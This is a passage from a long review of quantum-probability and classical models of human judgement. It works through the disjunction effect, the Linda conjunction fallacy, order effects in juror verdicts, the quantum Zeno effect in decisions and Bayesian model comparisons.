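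Their explanation is that telling someone the result is different from conditioning on it. A classical conditional probability such as Pr(play | win) belongs to one fixed set of conditions. Among people who do not know the result, those whose coin came up a winner play exactly as often as the rest, so the law of total probability holds trivially. Telling people the result creates a new set of conditions with its own probabilities. The axioms do not relate these probabilities to the original ones, just as they do not relate the probabilities in a court that asks for a verdict to those in a court that does not.

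Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a test that does follow from the sure-thing principle. If W, L and U are the shares of people who would play after a win, after a loss and without knowing, then

W + L − 1 ≤ U ≤ W + L

The left-hand side is the smallest possible share of people who would play in both known cases. Under the principle, all of them must also play when they do not know the outcome. The right-hand side is the largest possible share who would play in at least one known case. For Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28, which is below the 36 per cent who played without knowing the outcome. The averages are therefore compatible with a population in which everyone obeys the principle.

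Shafir and Tversky's other well-known experiment fails the test. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the opponent does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants played a series of games, each against a different opponent. They defected in 97 per cent of games when they heard that the opponent had defected, in 84 per cent when they heard that he had cooperated, and in 63 per cent when they heard nothing. The last figure is below the lower limit of 0.97 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.81, so some people must have violated the sure-thing principle.

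*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* shows that even these figures are compatible with the axioms. If the law of total probability refers to the move a participant expects from the opponent, rather than the opponent's actual move, then the usual argument treats the rates among people who were told the opponent's move as the rates among people who expect that move. This amounts to assuming that every uninformed participant is already certain of one move or the other. The 2026 model drops this assumption and sorts participants by how strongly they expect defection.

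Three groups of uninformed participants are enough to reproduce the observed defection rate of 63 per cent. Suppose that 10 per cent are sure the opponent will cooperate, another 10 per cent are sure he will defect, and the remaining 80 per cent are unsure. If these groups defect 84, 97 and about 56 per cent of the time respectively, the total is 0.084 + 0.097 + 0.449 = 0.63. The law of total probability holds, with three terms instead of two.

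The paper proves that the same construction can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the three rates alone could never refute it. The match shows that the experiment's results are consistent with the axioms of probability, but it does not explain why unsure people defect so much less. Explaining that would require measuring how often people with in-between expectations defect, which the published experiments have not done. In the model, the unsure participants obey the axioms but still violate the sure-thing principle, because they decline an action that most of them would take in either known case.

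The quantum model, by contrast, can produce only certain triples, and the Prisoner's Dilemma figures are not among them. An uninformed participant's state is a weighted sum of the states she would be in after learning each move. Her projection onto "cooperate" is therefore the sum of two vectors, with lengths √(0.03p) and √(0.16(1 − p)), where p is the probability she gives to the opponent's defection. The sum is longest when they point the same way, and even then its squared length, which is her probability of cooperating, is at most 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19 for any p. Under the model, she must therefore defect at least 81 per cent of the time. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive the same limit for people who obey the sure-thing principle, and a similar argument gives their upper limit.

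So interference can push the rate below both informed rates, as it can for the gamble, but not as low as 63 per cent. This limit assumes that learning the opponent's move only projects the participant's state. A quantum modeller can avoid the limit by assuming that the information also affects people's thinking in some other way, but a classical modeller can make the same assumption.

### Linda

Tversky and Kahneman's conjunction fallacy is the other finding that quantum modellers explain by interference. Participants read about Linda, who studied philosophy and took part in the anti-nuclear movement, and judge how likely various statements about her are. Many rank "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

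Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated the Linda study with 1,032 people under a preregistered plan and found the conjunction fallacy again. People may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they make no mistake. Researchers have tested this by adding that statement to the list. Such clarifications often lower the rate of the fallacy but rarely eliminate it, according to Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*. The word "probability" does not cause the confusion either, because people also prefer to bet on a conjunction. Busemeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people would rather bet that cigarette taxes will rise and teenage smoking will fall than simply that teenage smoking will fall.

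In the quantum model, "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible, so a person judges the conjunction in two steps, projecting her state first onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller". In Busemeyer and Wang's illustration, projecting directly onto "bank teller" gives a squared length of 0.02, while projecting onto "feminist" first gives 0.09. These values arise, for example, if the lines lie in a plane with "feminist" 10° from the state and "bank teller" 72° further in the same direction.

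| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist, then bank teller | 0.970 × 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Not feminist, then bank teller | 0.030 × 0.905 | 0.027 |
| Interference | | −0.101 |
| Bank teller, judged directly | | 0.019 |

The conjunction is judged more probable than the single statement because the interference term is negative and larger in magnitude than the probability of the route through "not feminist". The juror can make the same error. In the state S−, she would punish with probability 0.067 if asked directly, but "guilty, then punish" has probability 0.375.

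Busemeyer and colleagues interpret the geometry in terms of what people can imagine. Linda is hard to picture as a bank teller from her story. Once a person thinks of her simply as a feminist, many details of the story drop away, and a bank teller becomes easier to picture because some feminists work in banks. This gives a formal version of two of Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics, representativeness and availability. The projection measures how well Linda represents a category, and thinking of her as a feminist first makes the bank teller category more available.

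The explanation depends on the order of the steps. If a person judged "bank teller" first, the second projection could only shorten the vector, and no fallacy could occur. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore add to the quantum rules the assumption that people consider the more likely event first. They argue that features matching the story come to mind sooner and that people tend to ask questions they expect to answer with "yes".

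With this assumption, the model makes several predictions that do not depend on the angles. One is that the conjunction can never seem more likely than its likelier part. The average ratings in Morier and Borgida's 1984 study fit this prediction: 0.83 for "feminist", 0.60 for "feminist or bank teller", 0.36 for "feminist and bank teller" and 0.26 for "bank teller". People occasionally rate a conjunction above both parts, usually when both are very likely. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute this to random error.

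A second prediction is that asking about the unlikely event first should weaken the fallacy, since people can then start from the estimate they have just given. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues (2003) found this. When the conjunction came first, people rated it at 0.26 and the unlikely event at 0.18. When the unlikely event came first, the ratings were 0.17 and 0.14, which did not differ significantly.

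The quantum model also rules out a conjunction fallacy for a statement and its opposite. It gives "Linda is a feminist and is not a feminist" a probability of 0 because the two subspaces are perpendicular. If people instead averaged the two likelihoods, as an older theory proposes, they would give the contradiction an intermediate probability. Experiments with mutually exclusive events show much smaller errors, as the quantum model predicts. Classical probability also gives 0, so this finding counts against averaging but does not favour the quantum model over the classical one.

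The model's hardest prediction to accept is that the fallacy occurs only if the likely event makes the unlikely one more probable. In the illustration, the probability that Linda is a bank teller rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.10 once a person concludes that she is a feminist. Busemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such dependence makes the fallacy more frequent. But it is odd in the Linda story, where feminism is part of what makes the bank job seem unlikely. The model works here only if people forget most of the story when they move on to the second question.

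### Objections to the quantum account

Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi argue in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy* (2013) that the fallacy depends mainly on how strongly the description supports the added detail, not on how probable that detail is. In one of their examples, a man called O. has a degree in violin performance. People more often overrate "O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" than "O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella". Owning an umbrella is the more probable detail, but the violin degree supports only the music lessons.

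The quantum probability of a conjunction is the probability of its more likely part multiplied by the probability of the other part given the first. O. is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so the second factor must be larger for the music lessons. Thinking of O. as a music teacher would therefore have to make mountaineering easier to imagine than thinking of him as an umbrella owner does. Some choices of angles have this effect, so the finding does not refute the model, but it is hard to see a reason for choosing them other than to fit the data.

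Boyer-Kassem and colleagues instead tested the effect of question order. If "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible enough to cause the fallacy, people's answers should depend on which question comes first. In the illustration, "yes" to "feminist" and then to "bank teller" has probability 0.093, while the reverse order gives 0.019 × 0.095, or about 0.002. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* reports experiments of this kind, whose results conflicted with the models' predictions. One defence is that the original model describes the probabilities people report, so this experiment does not test it. But then the order effects found in opinion polls, which are also yes-or-no answers, no longer support the model's account of Linda.

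### Noise and samples

Classical modellers instead suggest that a person's underlying probabilities may obey Kolmogorov's axioms even though the process that turns them into a rating is noisy. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts published the best-known version in 2014. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting examples in memory, and with a small probability d she misreads each example, counting a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. The average estimate for an event with true probability p is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Random variation can lead a person to rate a conjunction above one of its parts on a given occasion, and if conjunctions are noisier than simple statements, the conjunction's average rating can be higher too.

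In the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), people imagine a few cases, count them correctly, and then adjust their estimate towards a half because the sample is small. Suppose a person's underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist and bank teller". If she draws ten cases for "bank teller" and adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", her average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125. If the conjunction is harder to imagine and she draws only four cases, her average estimate is (0.16 + 1)/6 = 0.193. She therefore commits the conjunction fallacy on average, even though her underlying probabilities are coherent.

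In classical probability, Pr(A) + Pr(B) equals Pr(A and B) + Pr(A or B). The noise models predict that average ratings should satisfy this equation even though individual ratings do not, provided the noise is the same for all four judgements, because its effects on the two sides then cancel. Costello and Watts found that the averages came close to doing so. The quantum model does not require this, so the finding favours the noise models. Morier and Borgida's ratings fit less well. The two single statements sum to 1.09 (0.83 + 0.26), while the conjunction and disjunction sum to 0.96 (0.36 + 0.60). The gap of 0.13 is hard to explain by noise alone, even if conjunctions and disjunctions are noisier, but it comes from a single story with 64 ratings for each statement.

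Huang and colleagues combine noise and interference in their quantum sequential sampler. They acknowledge that a theory of probability is unlikely to be enough without an account of how people produce their answers, which their group's earlier quantum models lacked. In the new model, a person first forms a subjective probability, following the Bayesian rules for some questions and the quantum rules for others. A sequential sampling process, which they model as a Markov process, then turns that probability into the rating the person reports.

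A new experiment compared the quantum sequential sampler, a new model, with the Bayesian sampler and produced one of the largest data sets on probabilistic reasoning so far. Participants made many related judgements about the same events, which makes it less likely that they misread a statement such as "bank teller". The researchers argue from the comparison that the quantum sequential sampler describes people's reasoning more accurately. The experiment also revealed an unexpected, systematic tendency to overestimate probabilities.

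The Bayesian sampler has difficulty explaining the overestimation because it pulls low estimates up and high estimates down by the same rule, so its average ratings for a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. The Born rule also makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the quantum rules do not explain the overestimation either. That part of the new model's advantage must come from its response stage, which a classical model could also use. Measuring what interference contributes would require giving the same response stage to a model with entirely classical subjective probabilities and comparing the fits.

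## Whether giving a verdict changes the juror

The quantum accounts of order effects and interference both rely on collapse, meaning that a juror who says "innocent" is afterwards in the state I, however doubtful she was before. If so, a court could keep her from changing her mind by asking for her verdict often enough. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) tested this prediction in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*.

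### Asking more often

In their model, a juror who thinks the man innocent starts in the state I, and each piece of evidence against him rotates her state a little towards G. Suppose the whole prosecution case rotates it by 90°. If the judge asks for her verdict only at the end, her state has reached G and she is certain to answer "guilty". Now suppose he asks three times, once after every 30°.

1. After the first 30°, her state is (1/2, √3/2), so she answers "innocent" with probability (√3/2)² = 3/4.
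2. If she does, her state collapses back to I, and the evidence so far no longer has any effect.
3. The next 30° starts from I again, so the probability is again 3/4, and the same goes for the last 30°.

The juror answers "innocent" all three times with probability (3/4)³ = 0.42. With N equally spaced judgements, the probability is cos²(90°/N) raised to the power N.

| Judgements | Rotation before each | "Innocent" at each | "Innocent" every time |
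|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30° | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 10° | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 1° | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

The probability rises towards 1 because, for small angles, the chance of a change is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. Asking every 10° instead of every 30° triples the number of judgements but cuts the chance of "guilty" at each one from 0.25 to 0.03. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a flying arrow never moves. Quantum theory implies that an unstable particle under continuous observation never decays.

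### The case against Smith

Yearsley and Pothos ran the same online experiment twice, with 450 people and then with 581. Participants read that a man called Dixon had died of an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claimed that his flatmate, Smith, had slipped the pills into his drink, and the defence claimed suicide. At this point 95 per cent of the first sample and 89 per cent of the second thought Smith innocent. The analysis covers only these people.

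Participants then read twelve pieces of evidence against Smith, such as his previous conviction for assault and Dixon's engagement to be married. The pieces were all weak and roughly equal in strength. One group gave a verdict only at the end. The other five groups gave verdicts at intervals of one, two, three, four and six pieces respectively.

The ideal calculation needs two corrections to describe real people. First, people sometimes give an answer that does not match their state of mind. The best estimates of this error were about 3 per cent per judgement in the first experiment and 1 per cent in the second. To represent it, Yearsley and Pothos replaced the projectors with slightly imprecise measurements. Second, a piece of evidence may count for less if it comes late in a series. In the quantum model, this decline starts again after each "innocent" verdict, because the state has returned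 to its starting point.

They compared this model with a Bayesian one that has the same error rate and the same response to evidence, but in which a judgement only reports the state of mind and leaves it unchanged. The fading of the evidence in this model therefore continues from the first piece to the last. (Yearsley and Pothos also tried the Bayesian model with fading that starts afresh, and it did worse.)

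The table uses an invented example to show how much the two models' predictions differ. It gives the probability of answering "innocent" every time if the evidence adds up to a rotation of 45° and does not fade, and people err 3 per cent of the time.

| Judgements | Quantum, no errors | Quantum, with errors | Bayesian, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
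| 12 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

In the Bayesian model, extra judgements only add chances to make a mistake. In the quantum model, they at first make the verdict less likely to change, but the accumulating errors eventually outweigh this effect.

Yearsley and Pothos used each group's first verdict after the evidence began to estimate the error rate and the two evidence parameters. This gave them only six data points for three parameters, and they excluded one as an outlier in the first experiment, so the close fit at this stage proves little. The later verdicts were a better test because neither model had any parameters left to adjust.

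In the first experiment, the share of people who answered "innocent" every time generally rose with the number of judgements but dipped at the highest number. In the second, it fell between one judgement and two, then rose. The quantum model attributes the fall to evidence losing force. In that sample this began after about six pieces, and a verdict halfway through restored the force of the rest. The data clearly favoured the quantum model over the Bayesian one in both experiments, and did so again when Yearsley and Pothos followed the group that judged after every piece.

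The rise in the first experiment counts against any model in which giving a verdict changes nothing, not only this Bayesian one. In such a model, the people who answered "innocent" all twelve times would be a subset of those who answered "innocent" at the end. By the conjunction rule, their share could not exceed the share of "innocent" verdicts in the group asked only once, whatever the error rate. The groups had 64 to 95 members each, so each share has a margin of error of ten points or more. Even so, the result is good evidence that giving a verdict affects later verdicts. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, a conference paper on the effect, classes it as a new kind of fallacy, since belief should depend only on the quality of the evidence.

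### Commitment and consistency

A verdict could also make people less likely to change their minds without any collapse, because people who have stated an opinion often want to appear consistent. The procedure encouraged this. Participants had to justify each verdict in writing, and a screen then reminded them of their answer.

Yearsley and Pothos consider a classical version of this idea, in which people treat the memory of an earlier verdict as further evidence for it. They reject it as ad hoc and say it would need fine tuning to reproduce the pattern. This is a fair point in favour of the quantum model, which predicts the size of the effect without an extra parameter. But they did not fit a model of commitment, so the experiment favours collapse only over a theory in which verdicts have no effect.

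Removing the written reasons and the reminders should weaken the effect if it comes from commitment, but not if it comes from collapse, which depends only on the answer. Collapse onto a line also implies, implausibly, that a juror who says "innocent" after eleven pieces of evidence is in exactly the state she was in before the first. A model in which "innocent" is a larger subspace could preserve some trace of the evidence, but the modeller would have to specify how much, so the prediction would no longer be free of adjustable parameters.

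### The same question twice

Smith's jurors heard new evidence between verdicts, but the simple theory has a more serious problem when jurors hear none. If the judge asks for a verdict, then about punishment, and then for the verdict again, one would expect nearly every juror to repeat her first answer.

In the juror's plane, many jurors change their verdict if they are asked about punishment before giving it again. Of 800 jurors in the state S+, 400 say "guilty" at first. Of these, 300 then say "punish", which leaves them in the state P, where the probability of saying "guilty" again is only 0.75, so 225 repeat it. The other 100 say "do not punish", which leaves them in the state N, and only 25 of them repeat "guilty". In all, 150 of the 400 reverse their verdict without having learned anything. If the judge had asked for the verdict twice in a row, all 400 would have repeated it.

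Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer himself, proved in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that no choice of angles or dimensions removes the difficulty. For the core of the proof, let A and B be the projectors onto "yes" to two questions.

1. Someone who has said yes to A and then yes to B is in a state along the vector BAS.
2. She is certain to say yes to A again only if this vector already lies in A's subspace, so that projecting it onto A changes nothing: ABAS = BAS.
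3. If this is true for every starting state S, then ABA = BA.
4. The matrix ABA stays the same when its rows and columns change places, so BA must do so too. But that exchange turns BA into AB. Therefore AB = BA.
5. If the projectors commute, the probability of any pair of answers is the same in both orders.

Projection therefore allows order effects or answers that are sure to repeat, but not both. The theorem requires answers to repeat only in the person's state and those close to it. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2022), in *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect*, strengthened it to cover a single state. They also proved that, under projection, answers repeat in a given state exactly when the distributive law holds for the two questions in that state. Repeating a question could therefore test whether people's reasoning obeys the distributive law, though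 a failure to repeat the answer might also mean that projection is the wrong account of how answering changes people.

Blurred measurements do not help either. Khrennikov and colleagues proved that a blurred measurement of the usual kind must be an ordinary projection if it always gives the same answer twice in a row, so the earlier theorem applies to it too. Blurred measurements suit tasks such as detecting a faint light, where people cannot recognise a stimulus they have already judged and often answer differently the second time.

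The theorem matters only if people give the same answer when asked a question again, and Khrennikov and colleagues had no systematic data on whether they do. They thought it nearly certain for questions such as whether Clinton is honest, but they acknowledged exceptions. For example, someone may say that she wants a chocolate bar, then say that she wants to lose weight, and then decline the chocolate.

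An obvious reply is that people remember what they said. Khrennikov and colleagues answer that anyone who appeals to memory here must explain why it does not interfere where the quantum model succeeds, and why ordinary psychology could not replace the quantum model altogether. They add that classical models can face the same problem. Some classical theories assume that people draw a fresh, partly random evaluation each time they answer, and experimenters who test these theories insert filler questions so that participants forget their earlier choices.

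### An experiment on repetition

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, replied with an experiment. They asked 325 Americans about twelve pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier surveys. For one pair, participants rated their approval of President Obama from 0 to 100, then their satisfaction with the state of the country, and then their approval of Obama again. To discourage recall, the researchers had participants memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two questions. When they repeated the Obama question, they reminded participants that they had just thought about the country and asked what they thought "at this moment".

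Busemeyer and Wang found that many ratings changed when participants repeated them. The standard deviation of each participant's changes across the twelve issues averaged about 10 points, and it was more than 15 for a quarter of participants. Repeated ratings also agreed more closely on issues where answers to the two different questions were more strongly correlated, as an earlier quantum model of rating scales predicted. That model uses 99 dimensions instead of two and seldom predicts a reversal. Even for the least compatible questions, the predicted probability of moving from one side of the scale to the other was only 0.10, so the difficulty is much milder with larger subspaces than in the juror's plane.

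The results are weak evidence for collapse, because measurement error would also move ratings on a 101-point scale. Busemeyer and Wang say that the two theories differ when the same question is asked twice in a row, since projection then requires identical answers and measurement error does not. But they left this condition out because they thought the shorter interval would make the comparison unfair and people could more easily recall their answers. Measurement error could also produce the pattern across issues, because a question that people answer erratically will correlate less well with itself when repeated and with any other question.

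Another problem is that the wording invited people to reconsider. Busemeyer and colleagues call the results controversial for this reason in their 2025 paper on memory. They also note that there is very little evidence even for the common assumption that people repeat an answer when asked twice in a row. A study with neutrally worded yes-or-no questions and a control group that answers the same question twice in a row would give a much clearer result.

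### Quantum instruments

A projector fixes both the probability of an answer and the person's state after giving it. A quantum instrument, which the physicists Davies and Lewis introduced in 1970, specifies the two separately. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and an answer's probability for a mixture of states must still be the weighted average of its probabilities for those states, but the state after an answer need not be the projection of the state before it.

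Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, combined order effects with the requirement that a repeated question always gets the same answer. In their first model, every person has a definite opinion on both questions. She answers the first question truthfully, and her opinion on the other then becomes the opposite of her answer. For example, if a juror who thinks the man guilty and wants him punished is asked first about guilt, she says he is guilty and then no longer wants him punished.

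- If the judge asks for the verdict first, she says "guilty", which changes her view of punishment. She then says "do not punish", and when he asks for the verdict again she repeats "guilty".
- If he asks about punishment first, she says "punish", then "innocent", and then "punish" again.

Her answers depend on the order of the questions, yet she always gives the same answer when asked a question again. The model cannot describe real opinion polls, because nobody in it ever gives the same answer to both questions, and most people did when asked about Clinton and Gore. It does prove that quantum theory allows order effects and repeatable answers together. The later version with three types of people, which also satisfies the QQ equality, is more realistic and works in a similar way. Once a person's second opinion has adjusted to fit their first answer, answering the second question changes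 nothing, so they give the first answer again when asked.

The repair drops the original explanation of order effects, because in both versions the projectors for the two questions commute, and order matters only because answering one question changes people's opinion on the other. Ozawa and Khrennikov draw this conclusion themselves and describe the quantum programme as saved, "well, maybe just for a while". Tull and Ozawa point out that a classical model in which answers alter opinions can also produce order effects while people give the same answer when a question is repeated.

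Busemeyer and colleagues compare this repair with two others that keep the questions incompatible and add a memory. In one, some people judge the repeated question afresh, while others in effect answer a different question, about what they said the first time. In the other, everyone who remembers an answer repeats it, and the questions work by projection only the first time people meet them. Ozawa and Khrennikov had left open in 2022 whether any instruments could combine incompatible questions with both effects, and this second model shows that some can. Under either model, a juror who has said "guilty" and then "punish" may repeat the verdict she remembers while privately beginning to doubt it.

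Memory makes these models more believable, but it also revives the challenge from 2014, because people's memory of their own answers might explain other effects that quantum modellers attribute to collapse, such as the Zeno effect in Smith's case. If everyone repeated a remembered verdict, all the participants who began with "innocent" would have kept to it through all twelve pieces of evidence, apart from slips, but many did not. The model with universal recall therefore also needs a rule for when new evidence makes people judge again. Depending on that rule, recall alone might account for much of the effect.

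## What a classical model can still reproduce

The order effects and interference that psychologists have measured contradict one classical account of a juror, in which she already holds opinions about guilt and punishment and a question only reveals them. A classical modeller can give up this account and keep all of Kolmogorov's axioms.

### Splitting the variables

The simplest way for a classical model to reproduce the answers in both orders is to treat a verdict given first and a verdict given second as separate variables, and likewise for views on punishment. The sample space then records four answers for each juror: the verdict she would give if asked for it first, the view on punishment she would then give, the view on punishment she would give if asked for that first, and the verdict she would then give. This makes 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. The probability of each is the product of its entry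 for the guilt-first order and its entry for the punishment-first order. For example, the outcome in which a juror would answer "guilty, punish" in one order and "punish, guilty" in the other has probability 0.375 × 0.700 = 0.26. Adding up the four outcomes with "guilty, punish" in the guilt-first order gives back 0.375, and adding up the four with "punish, guilty" in the punishment-first order gives back 0.700.

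The construction works for any two tables, but multiplying their probabilities makes the verdict a juror would give first independent of the verdict she would give second. A juror who would say "guilty" at the start is therefore no more likely than anyone else to say it after the punishment question. The modeller could choose more sensible probabilities for the sixteen outcomes, but the axioms do not determine which ones.

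### Three hidden states

A more natural model keeps one guilt question and lets an answer change the juror's state. Tull and Ozawa give a recipe that works for any pair of yes-or-no questions. The juror is in one of three hidden states: "fresh" before any question, "yes" after an answer of "guilty" or "punish", and "no" after the opposite answer. Each question moves her to "yes" or "no" at random, and she reports the state she lands in. The juror's figures give the following probabilities of a "yes".

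| Present state | "Guilty", if asked about guilt | "Punish", if asked about punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.5 | 0.933 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the judge asks about guilt first, "guilty, punish" has probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If he asks about punishment first, "punish, guilty" has probability 0.933 × 0.75 = 0.700. The model also reproduces the other six figures and the interference. A juror asked only about punishment says "punish" with probability 0.933, but a juror who has already given a verdict says it with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. Nobody in this model is in a superposition, and the probabilities along different routes add.

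The model is crude, because a juror who has just said "guilty" would repeat it with a probability of only 0.75. Tull and Ozawa fix this with nine states, which record the answer to each of the two questions as "yes", "no" or "not yet asked". A juror repeats any answer already recorded, and answers a new question with a probability that depends on the other answer. She then always gives the same verdict twice, even with the punishment question in between, and the order effects remain. Khrennikov and colleagues had proved that projection cannot produce both repeated answers and order effects.

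### A theorem about sequences

Tull and Ozawa sort classical models by what a question does to the hidden state. In a model they call Bayesian, the question leaves the state unchanged, although the answer may be random. Order cannot matter in such a model, because for a juror in a given hidden state, the probability of "guilty" and "punish" is the product of two fixed numbers, whichever question comes first. Averaging over many jurors does not make order matter. Interference is also impossible, because adding the probabilities for "guilty, punish" and "innocent, punish" gives the probability of "punish" in that state. The findings of order effects and interference therefore rule out every model in which answering leaves the hidden state unchanged.

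If a question may change the state, the restriction no longer applies. Tull and Ozawa prove that essentially any data from sequences of questions have a classical Markov model, provided that the probabilities of earlier answers do not depend on which question comes later. An experiment should meet this condition whenever participants do not know which question comes next. Every quantum model meets it too, so the condition does not distinguish quantum models from classical ones.

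The proof builds the hidden state out of the record.

1. Let the hidden state be the list of questions asked so far, with the person's answers.
2. When the next question comes, let her give each answer as often as people with the same list gave it. This is the probability of the longer list divided by the probability of the shorter one.
3. Multiply these fractions along the sequence. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability of the whole sequence, exactly as in the data.

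For the juror, the product is (0.5 / 1) × (0.375 / 0.5) = 0.375. Step 2 requires the condition because the probability of the shorter list must be the same whichever question follows.

A model of this kind stores the data without explaining them, and the number of hidden states grows quickly. Three yes-or-no questions that the court may ask in any order need 31 hidden states, and ten need about 2.4 billion, whereas one plane can represent any number of questions. The recipe also predicts nothing about the data it fits. The juror's two tables contain six independent numbers, since the four entries in each add up to 1, and the three-state model needs all six. The plane with real components needs only two, the angle of the state and the angle between the questions, and predicts the other four. Several of those predictions, the reciprocity equations, failed in the opinion polls. Tull and Ozawa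 concede that their classical models "essentially encode the entire probability distributions of the data". They would count a quantum model that explained a large data set with very few parameters as compelling evidence, even if a classical alternative were available.

Some classical models with disturbance are much less wasteful. Ozawa and Khrennikov, for example, model a population of people who adjust one opinion to agree or disagree with the other. Tull and Ozawa point out that this is an ordinary deterministic model with twelve hidden states, one for each combination of two yes-or-no opinions and one of three types of person. Each state determines the person's answer and her next state. The model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent. It has eleven adjustable proportions for the poll's six independent numbers, yet no choice of them can violate the QQ equality.

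### Fit and flexibility

The number of parameters in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it could have fitted. This is also true of projection models. However many dimensions they have, they cannot fit a poll that breaks the QQ equality, such as the one about Rose and Jackson. For pairs of yes-or-no questions, that limit is a good answer to the complaint that quantum models can fit anything.

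Tull and Ozawa observe, however, that every Bayesian model also satisfies the equality, because order makes no difference in such a model. They describe the equality as the partial absence of an order effect. It is informative only in data where order does matter, and even then it only suggests projections.

Single interference effects have no comparable safeguard, because the modeller can usually choose the phase after seeing the result. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* makes this criticism of the models it examines and calls only one of them predictive, Yukalov and Sornette's, which fixes the size of the interference term at 0.25 in advance. This rule does fairly well on Tversky and Shafir's gamble, where the term was −0.28, and on their Prisoner's Dilemma, where it was about −0.275 if one takes both moves of the opponent as equally likely. It does badly on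 the faces, where the term was +0.10. The paper itself rejects a fixed term, because decision problems differ, and calculates the phase from each experiment's data. This makes its network more flexible but harder to refute.

Bayes factors penalise a model for such freedom. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, where each probability is an average over all the parameter values the model allows. Suppose one model of the face task allows any attack rate from 0.24 to 0.94, all equally likely in advance, and a rival allows only rates from 0.65 to 0.75, also equally likely. If people then attack 69 per cent of the time, both models can fit the result perfectly. But the rival spreads its probability over a range one seventh as wide, so the Bayes factor is about 7 in its favour.

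Quantum modellers have run this kind of test. Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin compared a quantum model with one based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Their data came from a two-stage gambling experiment by Barkan and Busemeyer. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. One hundred people faced 16 gambles, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss, and went through the set twice. They had to play the first round of every gamble. Before seeing its result, they planned whether to play a second round if they won and if they lost. Then they saw the result and decided again, this time for real. The rules and stakes had not changed, so a consistent person would have followed the plan, but people often departed from it.

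The prospect-theory model explains this by a shift in what people compare. If each round can win $200 or lose $100, someone making a plan ignores the first round and weighs +$200 or −$100 against $0, while someone who has just won $200 weighs $400 or $100 against $200. In the quantum model, people making a plan are unsure of the first result, and this uncertainty interferes with their preferences until they see that result. The comparison between the two models favoured the quantum model.

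Fisher and colleagues repeated the comparison with a third model, a version of the priority heuristic that adds shifting reference points and differences between individuals. In the priority heuristic, people compare the worst outcomes of two options, then the probabilities of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stop at the first difference that is large enough. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence for the quantum model over both of the others.

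This is better evidence than a close fit, since the method penalises flexibility, but it comes from the same 100 people as before. Also, both rivals are particular theories of how people value money. Neither is a general classical model in which thinking about a result, or learning it, changes a hidden state, so we cannot tell from this comparison how such a model would have fared.

*Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) also shows how much the choice of rival model can matter. Participants watched a display of moving dots and judged the direction of motion. The task is harder when coherence, the share of dots that move together, is low. The study estimated each participant's parameters from some conditions and used them to predict others, which keeps a flexible model from gaining an advantage by fitting noise. It scored the predictions with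 a statistic based on the log likelihood and summed the differences between the models over all participants. Positive numbers in the table favour the quantum model and negative numbers favour the Markov model.

| Coherence | Against the original Markov model | Against a revised Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 350 | 198 |
| 4% | 306 | 165 |
| 8% | 260 | −26 |
| 16% | 40 | −130 |

The original Markov model (first column) did worse than the quantum model at every coherence level. The revised Markov model (second column) did better than the quantum model when the motion was easier to see, but still did worse at low coherence. According to the study, the revised model's overall accuracy was comparable to the quantum model's. This suggests that a good part of the quantum model's original lead came from comparing it with a weak Markov model.

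Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) review the links between quantum science and biology in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*. They object that flexible quantum models of decisions can fit existing data without making distinctive predictions. They want researchers to register predictions before collecting new data, and to compare models in ways that penalise flexibility. The QQ equality comes closest to meeting that standard, because Wang and Busemeyer derived it before the test on 70 surveys, although the exemption for surveys that introduce new information was added late.

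### Questions answered side by side

Comparisons of fit can make a classical model look clumsy, but they cannot rule out every classical model, because every set of sequences has one. Ruling them all out requires a different kind of data.

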